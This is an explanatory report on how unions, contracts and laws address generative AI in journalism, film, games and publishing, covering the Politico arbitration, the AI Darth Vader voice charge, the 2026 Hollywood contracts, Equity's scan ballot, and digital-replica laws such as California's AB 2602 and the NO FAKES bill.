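After the ruling, the union and the company spent almost six months negotiating a remedy. Under the deal, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, Politico will close Report Builder and not revive Live Summaries. The wording suggests that the summaries had already stopped, while subscribers could still use Report Builder. The announcement mentions no payment to the journalists.

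Withdrawal is a substantial remedy for a permanent product like Report Builder, even after 14 months, but a much weaker one for a tool built to cover a four-day convention. A company that wanted AI for a single event could break the notice term, use the tool and lose the case long after it had stopped needing the tool.

Politico can still introduce other AI tools if it gives notice and bargains. In a statement to staff, management accepted the ruling but added that "we do not plan on being left behind" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

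The NewsGuild called the decision an important precedent for the US news industry. Other unions can cite it, but labour arbitrators do not have to follow one another's decisions, and each interprets the contract in dispute. A ruling a few days later shows how easily a notice claim can fail. The transport company Transdev had to give its union ten days' notice of new policies or procedures. It created a supervisor's job without that notice, and the arbitrator found no breach because a job was neither a policy nor a procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025). The case did not involve AI, but a union whose contract has the same wording, and does not name AI tools as Politico's did, could lose a dispute over a chatbot for the same reason.

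### Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*

On 19 May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies. The charge was against Llama Productions, which had signed the union's contract and is a subsidiary of Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The union alleged that Llama had "failed and refused to bargain in good faith" before using an AI voice for Darth Vader, Newsday reported.

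An unfair labor practice charge alleges a breach of the National Labor Relations Act, unlike a grievance, which alleges a breach of contract. Section 8(a)(5) requires employers to bargain with a union over pay and working conditions. Such a charge was useful to SAG-AFTRA in May 2025 because its members were still on strike over the games contract, and the new terms on speech generated during play did not yet bind anyone.

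The voice belonged to James Earl Jones, who died in 2024. *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, by Carcasole, reports that Jones had signed a deal with the voice-AI company Respeecher that allowed such use of his archived recordings. His family supported the project, and SAG-AFTRA did not dispute their right to agree to it. The union filed its complaint on behalf of other actors, who had imitated Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games.

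Jones's estate could permit the use of his voice, but it had no authority to bargain for the actors who imitate it. Suppose Epic would otherwise have hired one of them for ten sessions at $1,000 each. The estate's consent does not settle whether Epic could remove that $10,000 of union work without first talking to the union.

Epic might have argued that the union had already given up the right to bargain over this. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, pointed to management-rights clauses, which reserve certain decisions to the company. If such a clause clearly lets an employer introduce new technology, the employer can argue that the parties settled the question when they signed.

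Nobody ruled on these arguments. The union dropped the charge by 31 July 2025, according to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice*. The report relies on posts on X and notes that neither side had confirmed them. The timing is plausible because members had ratified the new games contract about three weeks earlier.

That contract may not give the union much more control over a similar case, because it exempts replicas from an authorised third party, and Epic could argue that the Vader voice is one. Carcasole reports that in April 2026 Epic extended the technology so that people who build their own *Fortnite* games can add talking AI characters.

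Winning the charge might not have achieved much either, because the board can order an employer to bargain or make up lost pay but cannot impose fines. The board may also be slow, since the Columbia Journalism Review described it as underfunded and understaffed even before President Trump's changes.

### Uses that leave no public trace

Politico's journalists could see the summaries on a public web page, but a screenwriter cannot see an executive asking a chatbot to rank submitted scripts, and an author cannot see an editor pasting a manuscript into one. A clause about new tools is also hard to apply to these uses, because there may be no launch to trigger it. MediaPost quotes Mathias Döpfner, the head of Politico's owner Axel Springer, telling staff that "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI". Under a policy like that, AI use can spread through many small decisions that nobody announces.

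One way to enforce AI clauses is to require companies to report their AI use. Game companies have to send actors a report on their replicas within 90 days of release. Some news contracts require the employer to label AI-generated content, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. A company can still hide its use, but it then also breaches the reporting requirement, and a false report gives the union a specific statement to check against other evidence. Labels don't reveal uses that never reach the public, such as asking a chatbot to assess a script.

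A union can also ask an employer how it uses AI. US employers generally have to give a union the information it needs to represent its members, and the WGA expressly preserved this right in its 2026 contract. IATSE Local 729, a branch of the film crews' union, links to a sample AI information request written by David Rosenfeld and warns users to adapt it to their own situation. A union might usefully ask a studio which AI programs it pays for, which departments use them and whether anyone has uploaded scripts. The studio could more easily resist a general request for information about all its AI.

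Authors have no such right unless they put it in the contract. They could ask the publisher to confirm in writing each year which AI systems have processed the book and whether any supplier has used it to train AI.

### When software accuses the author

Publishers that suspect an author of using AI may have nothing to go on but the manuscript and a detection program. Even a fairly accurate program can be misleading if few authors break the rule.

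Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 manuscripts through a program that catches 90% of those with undisclosed AI text and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | 50 contain AI text | 10 contain AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 19 | About 20 |
| Chance that a flagged author is honest | 30% | 69% |

In most civil cases, the side alleging a breach has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred. In the right-hand column, a flag alone would not meet that standard, because most of the flagged authors are honest. The publisher can't tell which column applies, because it doesn't know how many of its authors secretly use AI. Real programs may do better or worse than this one, and their error rates can change whenever a new model writes differently.

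A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions. If the contract gives an accused author time to respond, as the Authors Guild's translator contract does for disputed translations, the author can produce notes, drafts and the document's editing history. These records are not conclusive, but they are better evidence than a percentage from a program neither side can inspect.

A clause that allows business records as evidence is best for performers who need to prove that a replica is theirs. SAG-AFTRA's animation terms include such a clause, but its games contract does not.

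### Audits and secrecy

Unions know how to check payments. The three Hollywood unions have a joint programme to audit residuals, and the WGA's 2026 contract funds it until 2030. The major studios must report domestic and foreign income separately and break out revenue from subscription streaming, pay television and download rentals. An auditor can compare these figures with a distributor's accounts.

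The WGA's summary of the contract lists no equivalent audit for AI. Many publishing contracts let an author inspect the publisher's accounts, but an inspection would reveal a training licence only if it brought in money. If the publisher trained its own tool on the book, the accounts would show no income from that use.

Audit rights over AI are a bargaining aim elsewhere. The American Federation of Teachers' *AI Toolkit* (2026) mentions a right to audit generative AI systems. For creative work, such a clause would need to specify the records covered, including lists of works used for training, logs of what staff uploaded and contracts with AI suppliers, and should say how long the company must keep them. If a supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, an audit the following year won't be able to examine them.

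Even when a union learns the facts, such as the price of a studio's training licence, a confidentiality agreement may stop it from sharing them. An author whose contract includes the Authors Guild's optional consent wording at least sees the licence terms before the publisher signs.

Arbitration is private too, which weakens its effect on other companies. Much of what is known about Politico's defence comes from a hearing transcript obtained by Nieman Lab, a journalism news site. If SAG-AFTRA won a large award over a synthetic performer and had to keep it secret, other producers would have no reason to change their plans. A union could ask for the right to publish each award with the commercial figures removed.

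### Putting a price on the loss

When an employer wrongly dismisses someone, an arbitrator can order the employer to reinstate them. In August 2026, an arbitrator ordered the Washington Post to reinstate the columnist Karen Attiah (Williams, 2026). Lost salary is also easy to calculate. Politico's journalists kept their jobs and salaries but said that unedited errors damaged their reputations. That loss was harder to state in dollars because nobody could say how large it was.

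SAG-AFTRA's film contract leaves damages open for the wrongful use of a synthetic performer, while its commercials contract fixes the penalty at what a human would have earned. With a fixed sum, the union does not have to argue about the size of the loss.

The PEN Guild contract requires higher severance pay if layoffs are related to AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. The word "related" is the clause's weak point, because a company that lays off staff while introducing AI can blame falling advertising revenue, and both may have contributed.

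An author could also ask for a clause that sets a fixed sum, such as $5,000, for each time the publisher allows training without consent. That would make a claim worth bringing in the earlier example, where the provable loss was only $2,125. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because US courts generally refuse to enforce one meant as punishment. An author who asked for $500,000 would risk getting nothing from the clause.

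A large award is also worthless if the company that owes it has no money or has passed the material to someone else. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 rule that the seller of a replica usually stays responsible after the sale is the best available model. An author could adapt it by making the publisher liable for any AI use by its suppliers and by foreign publishers that buy rights from it. The author could then claim against the publisher, which signed the contract, and the publisher would have a reason to choose its partners carefully.

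### Duties that end with a meeting

Some AI clauses are hard to enforce because the company has promised little. After an eight-day strike, technology workers at the New York Times won a committee "to discuss the potential impact" of generative AI. The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks, but managers can keep that promise by attending and listening, without changing their plans.

The WGA's term on training licences requires notice and discussion but no payment. If the union won an arbitration over a missing notice, the obvious remedy would be to require the notice and the meeting, but by then the developer might have finished training its model.

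Politico's duty to bargain was more useful, though it did not guarantee the union a veto either. It applied 60 days before launch, when the company could still change or abandon the tool, and skipping it was a clear breach. If a studio had to give similar notice before signing a training licence, the WGA would have something to bargain over.

A contract can also give people a right they can use without going to arbitration. In its 2026 negotiations, the union at the New York Times asked that reporters be allowed to remove their bylines if the paper used AI on their work without their knowledge. It also sought disclosure of AI use, human oversight and a share of licensing income. CJR reported that managers struck out or altered most of the AI proposals at a session on 27 April. Removing a byline would not stop publication, but a reporter could do it the same day, whereas the Politico grievance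 took 15 months to produce a ruling.

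## Bargaining power and how widely the clauses are adopted

Screenwriters and novelists may want the same contract terms on AI, but in the United States only screenwriters can legally refuse as a group to work without them. This gap in bargaining power explains much of the difference between film and book contracts. Strikes helped Hollywood's writers and actors win their first AI terms in 2023. In 2026 their unions added to those terms without striking, in negotiations that also aimed to rescue their health and pension funds.

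### Who may bargain together

US labour law gives employees of private companies the right to form a union, bargain through it and strike. Competition law normally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but Congress exempted employees who do so through a union.

Freelance authors do not clearly qualify for that exemption, because the law treats each of them as a separate business. If 500 novelists agreed not to sign with a large publisher unless it gave authors 85% of the income from AI training licences, the publisher could accuse them of fixing a price and organising a boycott. In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court doubted that the exemption protected the Dramatists Guild's minimum contract, because playwrights were not the producers' employees.

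The Authors Guild can therefore publish and explain clauses, but each author must decide alone whether to insist on them. This is probably also why the Guild only suggests percentages.

Screenwriters can strike because studios employ them, but that employment is also why studios own their scripts. Novelists keep their copyright but have no union that can stop work to defend it.

The European Union gives freelancers more room to bargain together. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines on when self-employed people who work alone can do so without breaking EU competition law. One test is whether a person earns at least half their income from a single client. A translator who earns €18,000 of €30,000 from one publisher passes, while one who earns the same total in equal parts from five publishers does not. The Commission also says it will not act against joint bargaining with a client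 that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million, so the second translator could still join others in negotiating with a publisher of that size.

The guidelines cover agreements on working conditions. That clearly includes a rule against making translators correct machine drafts, but less clearly a share of the income from licensing a finished book. A separate passage helps with the latter by protecting agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, though none of this forces a publisher to negotiate.

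Canadian law requires some companies to bargain with associations of self-employed artists. Under the federal Status of the Artist Act of 1992, a labour board can certify an association to represent these artists, and the association can then require a producer to bargain over minimum terms. The Act applies only to federal institutions and broadcasters, which leaves out most book publishers. Quebec has its own law, and a 2022 reform extended compulsory bargaining there to literature.

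| Who wants AI terms | Can they agree on joint minimum terms? | Must the other side bargain? |
|---|---|---|
| US screenwriters and actors employed by studios | Yes | Yes |
| US freelance authors | Only at the risk of a competition claim | No |
| Self-employed translators in the EU | Often | Not under the guidelines |
| Canadian freelancers working for a federally regulated broadcaster | Yes, through a certified association | Yes |
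| Quebec authors | Yes, through a recognised association | Yes |

### Whether an employer must bargain over AI

A US employer's duty to bargain over pay and working conditions does not cover every business decision that puts someone out of work. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limit lies. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to get the same work done for less money, and the Court held that it should have bargained first. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company gave up a nursing home as a client and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself.

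Replacing people with AI can resemble either case. If a game company stops hiring actors to record crowd chatter and uses AI voices for the same lines because they are cheaper, the union can rely on *Fibreboard*. If the company abandons scripted games and builds one whose characters improvise with each player, it can argue that it has changed its business. Many companies will want both to save money and to change their business.

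Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing union workers with AI is a form of subcontracting, and that having to bargain would not "significantly abridge" an employer's ability to run its business. The argument is strong for the crowd chatter but weaker for the improvising characters, because no actor could have recorded replies to questions that players had not yet asked.

By early 2026 the National Labor Relations Board had not decided a case on layoffs caused by AI. A union that brought the first one would risk a ruling that narrowed the duty to bargain for other unions too. A contract term that requires bargaining over AI avoids that risk. Politico's journalists, for example, did not have to prove that labour law required bargaining over AI tools, because their contract required it.

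The legal limit also affects what unions can strike for. An employer can refuse to discuss a demand that lies outside pay and conditions, and a union may not hold up a deal over it. A studio could argue that selling access to scripts it owns is purely a business decision. The WGA would have a better case if it asked for a payment each time a studio sold access, since residuals already pay writers when a studio reuses their work.

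Even where the duty applies, an employer can usually impose its last offer if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. The union then has to decide whether to strike.

### What the 2023 strikes changed

Before the writers' strike, the WGA proposed rules on AI. By the guild's account, the studios rejected them and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. After a 148-day strike, the studios accepted Article 72, which protects writers' pay and credit when a studio uses AI-generated text. The actors struck for 118 days and won the first consent rules for digital replicas in their main film and television contract. The two strikes overlapped for about ten weeks, which left the studios without most of their writers and actors.

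The directors settled in June 2023 without a strike and won less on AI, mainly a requirement that the studios consult them. But the writers were already on strike by then, and the studios badly needed a deal with someone.

AI was only one issue in these strikes, so the unions used some of their bargaining power to win better pay and staffing rules. Neither union won control over AI training.

A longer strike does not necessarily win more. The video game strike lasted about 11 months, longer than the writers' and actors' strikes combined, yet SAG-AFTRA had to accept the companies' test for identifying a performer. Games take years to make, so a company can often postpone recording dialogue and work on something else. The union had also let many smaller companies keep working under interim agreements. Those agreements won consent terms early but reduced the number of games the strike could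 delay.

### Health money and a longer contract

Another strike seemed unlikely in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) called the actors' negotiations "drama-free". Film and television production had shrunk, which made a strike harder for members to afford and probably less threatening to the studios.

The writers also had an urgent problem unrelated to AI. Screen Daily reported that their health plan's in-network costs had risen by 13% a year since 2019. The studios had wanted a five-year contract, and WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the union accepted a four-year one "in order to get" the increases its health fund needed.

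The companies' health contribution rises from 13% of a writer's earnings to 16.25%, then to 16.75% in the second year. A small part of the increase comes from the parental leave fund. The contract also raises the cap on the earnings that count. For a writer paid $300,000 for a screenplay, the contribution rises from $32,500 (13% of the first $250,000) to $48,750 (16.25% of the whole fee). The WGA expects $280 million in new money from the companies over four years. Its previous attempt to strengthen the health fund, in 2017, was expected to bring in $66 million over three years.

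| Union | Health or pension money in 2026 | Main new AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Health contributions up from 13% to 16.75% | Notice of some training licences, and discussion of pay |
| SAG-AFTRA | An extra 1% towards a merged pension plan | Tighter replica rules; a value test for synthetic performers; notice of some training licences |
| DGA | Health contributions up from 11.25% to 14% | Directors' control of AI footage; AI skills training; talks on training licences |

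The directors' health plan was on course to run out of reserves in 2030, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. To get higher contributions to the plan, the DGA had to accept changes that include individual premiums and a higher threshold for coverage. It also won a promise that leaders of some major studios would lobby for a federal tax incentive for film production, but only "when it is strategically advantageous to do so". For members short of work, that incentive may matter more than any AI clause.

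No union has announced that it dropped an AI demand to get this money, so the table does not prove a direct trade. It does show where the studios accepted a large and certain cost, whereas the writers' new AI term costs them almost nothing.

The actors closed most of the known gaps in the replica rules and got the value test without striking, which suggests that strikes aren't the only way to win AI terms. The studios may have agreed partly because they had few plans to use synthetic performers, so a restriction had little effect on them.

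The 2023 strikes probably helped too. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of the union's magazine, reports that the studios proposed the four-year term to make the industry more stable, and that the union agreed only once the studios had made it worthwhile. The studios evidently still think a strike is possible, since they were willing to give something in return for an extra year without one.

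### Smaller votes

All three unions' members approved the 2026 contracts, but far fewer writers and actors voted than in 2023.

| Vote | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| WGA, 2023 | About 9,000 votes | 99% |
| WGA, 2026 | 4,738 votes, from more than 11,000 members | 90.38% |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2023 | Just over 38% | Almost 80% |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2026 | 19.25% | 91.42% |
| DGA, 2026 | Not in the union's announcement | "Overwhelmingly" |

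The writers' vote shows some discontent. About 90 writers voted against the 2023 contract and 456 against the 2026 one, even though the total number of votes nearly halved. The 2026 contract also included small pay rises and cuts to health benefits, so the votes against it are not a reliable measure of writers' views on AI.

Among the actors who voted, support rose as turnout fell. Roughly 30% of all eligible members voted yes in 2023, when the AI terms had drawn loud criticism, and under 18% did in 2026. Low turnout may mean that members were content, or that many did not think the contract affected them. Fortune (2023) reported that all 145,000 members could vote in 2023, although only about 60,000 worked under the contract and had gone on strike.

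A union's leverage over an employer depends on how many of the workers that employer needs would stop work. Turnout in a ratification vote is a poor guide to that number, especially when most of the voters work for other employers.

### No main strike threat until 2030

Under three-year contracts, the writers and actors could have renegotiated and threatened a strike in 2029, but the longer term makes them wait until 2030. AI may change far more in that time than pay rates or health costs do. The AI character Tilly Norwood did not exist when the actors signed their 2023 contract, and by the 2026 talks a proposed tax had been named after it.

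Other contracts expire sooner. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract ends in March 2028 and its games contract in October 2028, so the union can seek new AI terms in those contracts and cite them to the studios two years later. Some of the employers are the same. Disney, for instance, helped negotiate the games contract and is also one of the major film studios.

The delay could also weaken a future strike. The studios had trouble in 2023 because they could not replace thousands of experienced writers and actors. If a studio can generate usable scripts and performances by 2030, it could hold out for longer. The 2026 ban on using replicas during a strike deals with part of this problem, but Article 72 does not stop a studio from filming an AI-generated script. A four-year contract is a better deal for writers if AI remains a poor substitute for them, but nobody could know in April 2026 whether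 it would.

### How Equity used a ballot and an American contract

After 18 months of talks with Pact had stalled, Equity threatened narrower action in December 2025 by asking its film and television members whether they would refuse to let producers scan them on set. EconoTimes reported that 99.6% of voters said they would, on a turnout of 75.1%. IBC put the number of eligible voters at 7,732 and Screen Daily put it at 7,746. Either figure means that about 5,800 performers backed a refusal.

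The ballot was only indicative, so members who refused a scan because of it would not have had the legal protection that follows a formal strike ballot. Equity said it would hold a formal ballot if Pact did not change its position. The indicative result made that threat credible because turnout was well above the 50% minimum that British law then required for a lawful strike vote.

Refusing scans would also have cost performers less than a full strike, since they could have kept earning. A Pact spokesperson told Screen Daily that most productions don't scan their cast, so the refusal would have disrupted films with many visual effects but barely affected ordinary television dramas. Pact nevertheless improved its offer a month later. The timing suggests that the ballot worked, although the two sides were due to resume negotiations in January anyway.

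In December Pact defended its earlier offer as consistent with terms in other countries. That comparison began to favour Equity in June 2026, when the American actors ratified a stronger contract and Equity declared it the minimum for Britain, as The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026) reported.

But the benchmark also led Equity to aim lower. In December its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, had wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" the American contract of 2023. By November Equity was recommending an offer that, like the American contract, did not require consent for AI training. A foreign contract is useful to a union whose own terms are behind, but it also gives employers a reason to offer no more.

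Pay may have made the compromise easier. For films with budgets above £50 million, the offer raises minimum fees by 24.1% over three years, including 17% in the first. The rise is 13.5% for films costing between £30 million and £50 million, and 9% for television. A performer's original fee would also cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so further payments would start sooner. Creamer adds that performers would get at least 72 hours' notice to submit a recorded audition.

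Voting closed on 30 November 2026, but the result does not appear to have been public by 5 December. If members rejected the offer, Equity would have to reopen talks or hold the formal ballot.

In June, Equity's members had already approved a British agreement that requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance. It covers programmes made for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster, and Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* identifies the other party as TAC, the trade body for independent Welsh television producers. Pact represents a much larger industry, but the S4C deal let Equity point to British producers who had accepted a consent rule.

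Within the United States, AI terms spread in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that agreements on animation, sound recordings and video games included similar protections after the actors' 2023 film contract. The terms can become weaker as they spread, as the replica terms did in video games.

### How many contracts have AI terms

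The clearest count comes from American journalism. The NewsGuild had AI language in more than three dozen contracts by May 2025. In July 2026, Allwork.Space (2026) reported that the number had reached roughly 85 to 90.

That is fast for contracts that usually come up for renewal only every few years. But the count gives a contract that only creates a staff committee to discuss AI the same weight as Politico's. The figure is also hard to interpret without the total number of contracts, since 90 out of 100 would be much more impressive than 90 out of 500.

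A national survey of union members suggests that weaker terms are the most common. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that about 38% of those surveyed reported at least one contract provision on these systems, most commonly a requirement that the employer tell workers it used them. Because the survey covered many industries and asked about software that manages or monitors staff, the 38% does not show what share of creative contracts have terms on generative AI. The survey also relied on what members knew about their own contracts.

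Equity says that 90% of British film and television production uses its agreements with Pact, and that more than three-quarters of the artists working under them are union members. The union gave the 90% figure while threatening action, but if it is roughly right, acceptance of the November offer would extend AI terms to most British productions without any performer having to ask for them.

In the wider American workforce, nearly 90% of workers, about 130 million people, have no union to represent them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). This average is a poor guide to creative work. A major studio film is likely to have a union cast, while a company recording a training video may hire a voice actor without a union contract. US union statistics also normally leave out the self-employed, so most novelists would not appear in them. We cannot use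 these statistics to work out what share of screen and voice work has no union coverage.

No reliable adoption rate exists for the clauses that authors, translators and freelance voice actors negotiate alone, because their contracts are private and nobody has to register them. The known examples, from HarperCollins' opt-in to C.H. Beck's strict terms for its own authors, show no consistent pattern.

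A survey of agents could fill much of this gap, but it would have to cover more than whether a contract mentions AI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 authors ask for the Authors Guild's reservation clause and 120 get it. That is 60% of the authors who ask, but the clause protects only 12% of all the authors. If another 300 sign AI terms that their publisher wrote, 42% of the contracts mention AI, and most of those clauses may protect the publisher.

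## Laws that copy, require or override AI contract terms

California law makes certain digital replica clauses unenforceable, which gives a freelance voice actor there some protection even if a client won't sign a rider. Other laws give performers rights against people they have no contract with, or affect whether an author's refusal to allow AI training binds a developer who never signed anything. The table sorts the main laws and proposals by their effect on contracts, as of early December 2026.

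| Effect on contracts | Law or proposal | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voids bad clauses | California's AB 2602; similar laws in New York and Illinois | "unenforceable only as it relates to a new performance" (AB 2602) | In force |
| Gives rights against outsiders | Tennessee's ELVIS Act; California's AB 1836; the federal NO FAKES bill | "the right to authorize" a replica (NO FAKES) | State laws in force; federal bill stalled |
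| Gives a reservation wider effect | Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive | Rights "expressly reserved" by their holders | In force |
| Could undo contract gains | UK exception for AI training; US drafts overriding state AI laws | State laws "targeting the development of AI models" (House draft) | Not enacted |

### The three conditions in California

AB 2602 became section 927 of California's Labor Code. It covers contracts for personal or professional services, and a clause fails only if it meets all three conditions in the text, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* reproduces:

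1. **Replacement.** The clause lets a company create and use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have performed in person.
2. **No description.** The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". It needs none for uses that fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded.
3. **No representation.** The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly stated and signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

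The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 2602* (2024), quotes a clause that the bill's author wanted to void. The clause gives a company a performer's "simulated" voice and likeness in all media, "throughout the universe and in perpetuity", for no extra pay.

Suppose an actor signed that clause in 2019 for a web series, and in 2027 the producer uses the actor's replica to generate a new season. The producer cannot rely on the clause because the replica does work the actor would have done, the clause describes no particular use, and no lawyer or union represented the actor, but the clause could be enforceable if one of these facts were different.

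| Change to the example | Effect on the clause |
|---|---|
| A lawyer negotiated the replica rights, and the actor initialled clear commercial terms | Survives, however vague the description |
| An agent who is not a lawyer negotiated it | Still void |
| The clause describes the replica's scenes in the new season | Survives, although nobody advised the actor |
| A union contract that addresses replicas covers the series | Survives AB 2602, but the producer must follow the union's terms |
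| The producer only repairs a line from the first season | Probably survives for that use |

The text of AB 2602 doesn't support the committee commentary's suggestion that even a specific clause would fail if the performer had no representation. The law only removes a company's contractual permission for some uses of replicas and sets no penalty, although the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) said the bill would "forbid" them.

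An actor who wants money needs a separate claim. California already lets people sue over the use of their voice or likeness on products or in advertising, so an actor has an obvious claim if the replica appears in a commercial, but a less certain one if it appears in a drama. AB 2602 also does not affect exclusivity terms, so the actor in the example might stop the new season and still be unable to license the replica to a rival producer.

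AB 2602 can void clauses signed years earlier, which raised a constitutional question because the US and California constitutions both restrict laws that substantially impair existing contracts. The committee's analysis argued that the law affects few clauses, and that the parties to an old contract probably never expected the word "simulated" to make the performer obsolete. It also argued that courts usually accept such a law if it has a legitimate public purpose.

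New York avoided most of this problem because its law covers only contracts signed or modified on or after 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The 2019 clause would therefore survive there unless the parties had modified the contract on or after that date. Illinois' Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, in force since August 2024, has much the same three conditions as California's law.

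### How union wording became law

California's legislators took the central phrase of AB 2602 from the actors' contract, at the studios' request. The bill originally had a stricter test.

| Date | Document | Description it requires |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract | "reasonably specific description of the intended use" |
| 15 April 2024 | AB 2602, before the committee's amendments | One that would "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" |
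| September 2024 | AB 2602, as signed | "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" |
| June 2026 | NO FAKES bill, as reported to the Senate | "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" |

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had objected that the bill was "an effort to legislate a subject of collective bargaining" and would override the new contract. The Assembly committee adopted most of the changes the association requested. According to the committee's analysis, some of these changes, including the description test, reflect the wording of the collective agreement.

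SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 2602, but its own contract helped the studios weaken the bill. A company could more easily have broken a duty to detail "all" uses than the final version's duty to be reasonably specific. The studios had little reason to resist the final version, since they already had to meet a similar standard for union actors. By July 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) listed no opposition and described the bill as "building off the negotiated settlement of the strikes".

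The idea for a law predates the settlement. Assemblymember Ash Kalra put similar language into AB 459 in 2023, while the actors were still on strike, and reintroduced it in February 2024. According to a press release from his office, union actors might now have safeguards in a collective agreement, unlike other performers such as voice actors (Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, 2024). *Assemblymember Kalra's AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas* (Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, 2024) credits SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation as sponsors and acknowledges feedback from the studios' and record labels' trade bodies.

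As introduced, the bill also covered clauses that let a company use a person's voice and likeness to train generative AI, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The unions had lost that provision by the April version, so the final law has the same gap on training as the studio contract.

The shared phrase also has different consequences in the two documents. SAG-AFTRA's contract requires a description even if the actor has a lawyer, whereas under AB 2602 a lawyer's involvement can keep a clause enforceable without one. The contract also usually requires payment for the replica's work, while the statute sets no minimum payment.

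The exceptions don't match exactly either. The 2026 contract ties changes to the script the actor received, but AB 2602 refers only to the recording's "fundamental character". A producer who turned a comforting scene into a threat would probably fail both tests, but one who added a cheerful, unscripted speech might have a better argument under the statute. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in March 2025 that nobody had yet clarified how specific a description must be. An arbitrator's ruling on the contract could guide a court but would not bind it.

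Since June 2026, New York law has required advertisers to disclose that a commercial contains a synthetic performer. The law's definition of the term closely resembles the one in SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract and appears to have been borrowed from it. SAG-AFTRA's president, writing in the union's magazine, reported speaking in favour of a similar disclosure bill in California, SB 1050. Disclosure does not give the replaced actor a job or a fee.

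### Rights against people who signed nothing

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives individuals a claim against anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without permission. The Act counts a simulation as the person's voice. It therefore applies to a stranger who clones a voice from a podcast and publishes the result, a case where voiding a contract clause would not help. It also covers people who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. This would include a website built to imitate one singer, but probably not a general speech model.

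The music industry led the campaign for that law. In California, SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 1836, which protects performers after death. Since the 1980s, state law had exempted expressive works such as plays, books and films from the rights of a dead celebrity's heirs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that AI had made this exemption outdated, because a producer could now create a whole new performance without paying the family.

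Under AB 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a "deceased personality" into an audiovisual work or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. The heirs can claim even against a producer who never employed the performer. But the performer's likeness must have had commercial value at death, so the family of an unknown background actor may have no claim.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that AB 1836 exempted uses such as news and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains for advertisers, lists other exemptions, including historical or biographical portrayals and fleeting appearances. A film about a dead actor's life could therefore use a replica to portray the actor, but a thriller that cast the replica as a detective would need consent. SAG-AFTRA called AB 1836 and AB 2602 part of its "mosaic of protections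 in law and contract".

### The NO FAKES bill and the ten-year licence

The NO FAKES Act would give people a national right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to advance it on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. It had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

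The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would limit what a performer can sign away. A living adult's licence would be valid for at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence would last at most five years, end when the child turns 18 and need a court's approval.

If the bill were law when a freelance voice actor signed a thirty-year licence in 2027, the licence would end in 2037. A game released in 2036 with the actor's replica could stay on sale, because the bill lets licensed works continue. The company would need another licence to generate new dialogue in 2038, and the actor could ask for more money or refuse. The bill would not shorten licences signed before its enactment, so a company that wants a thirty-year licence has a reason to sign one before the bill becomes law.

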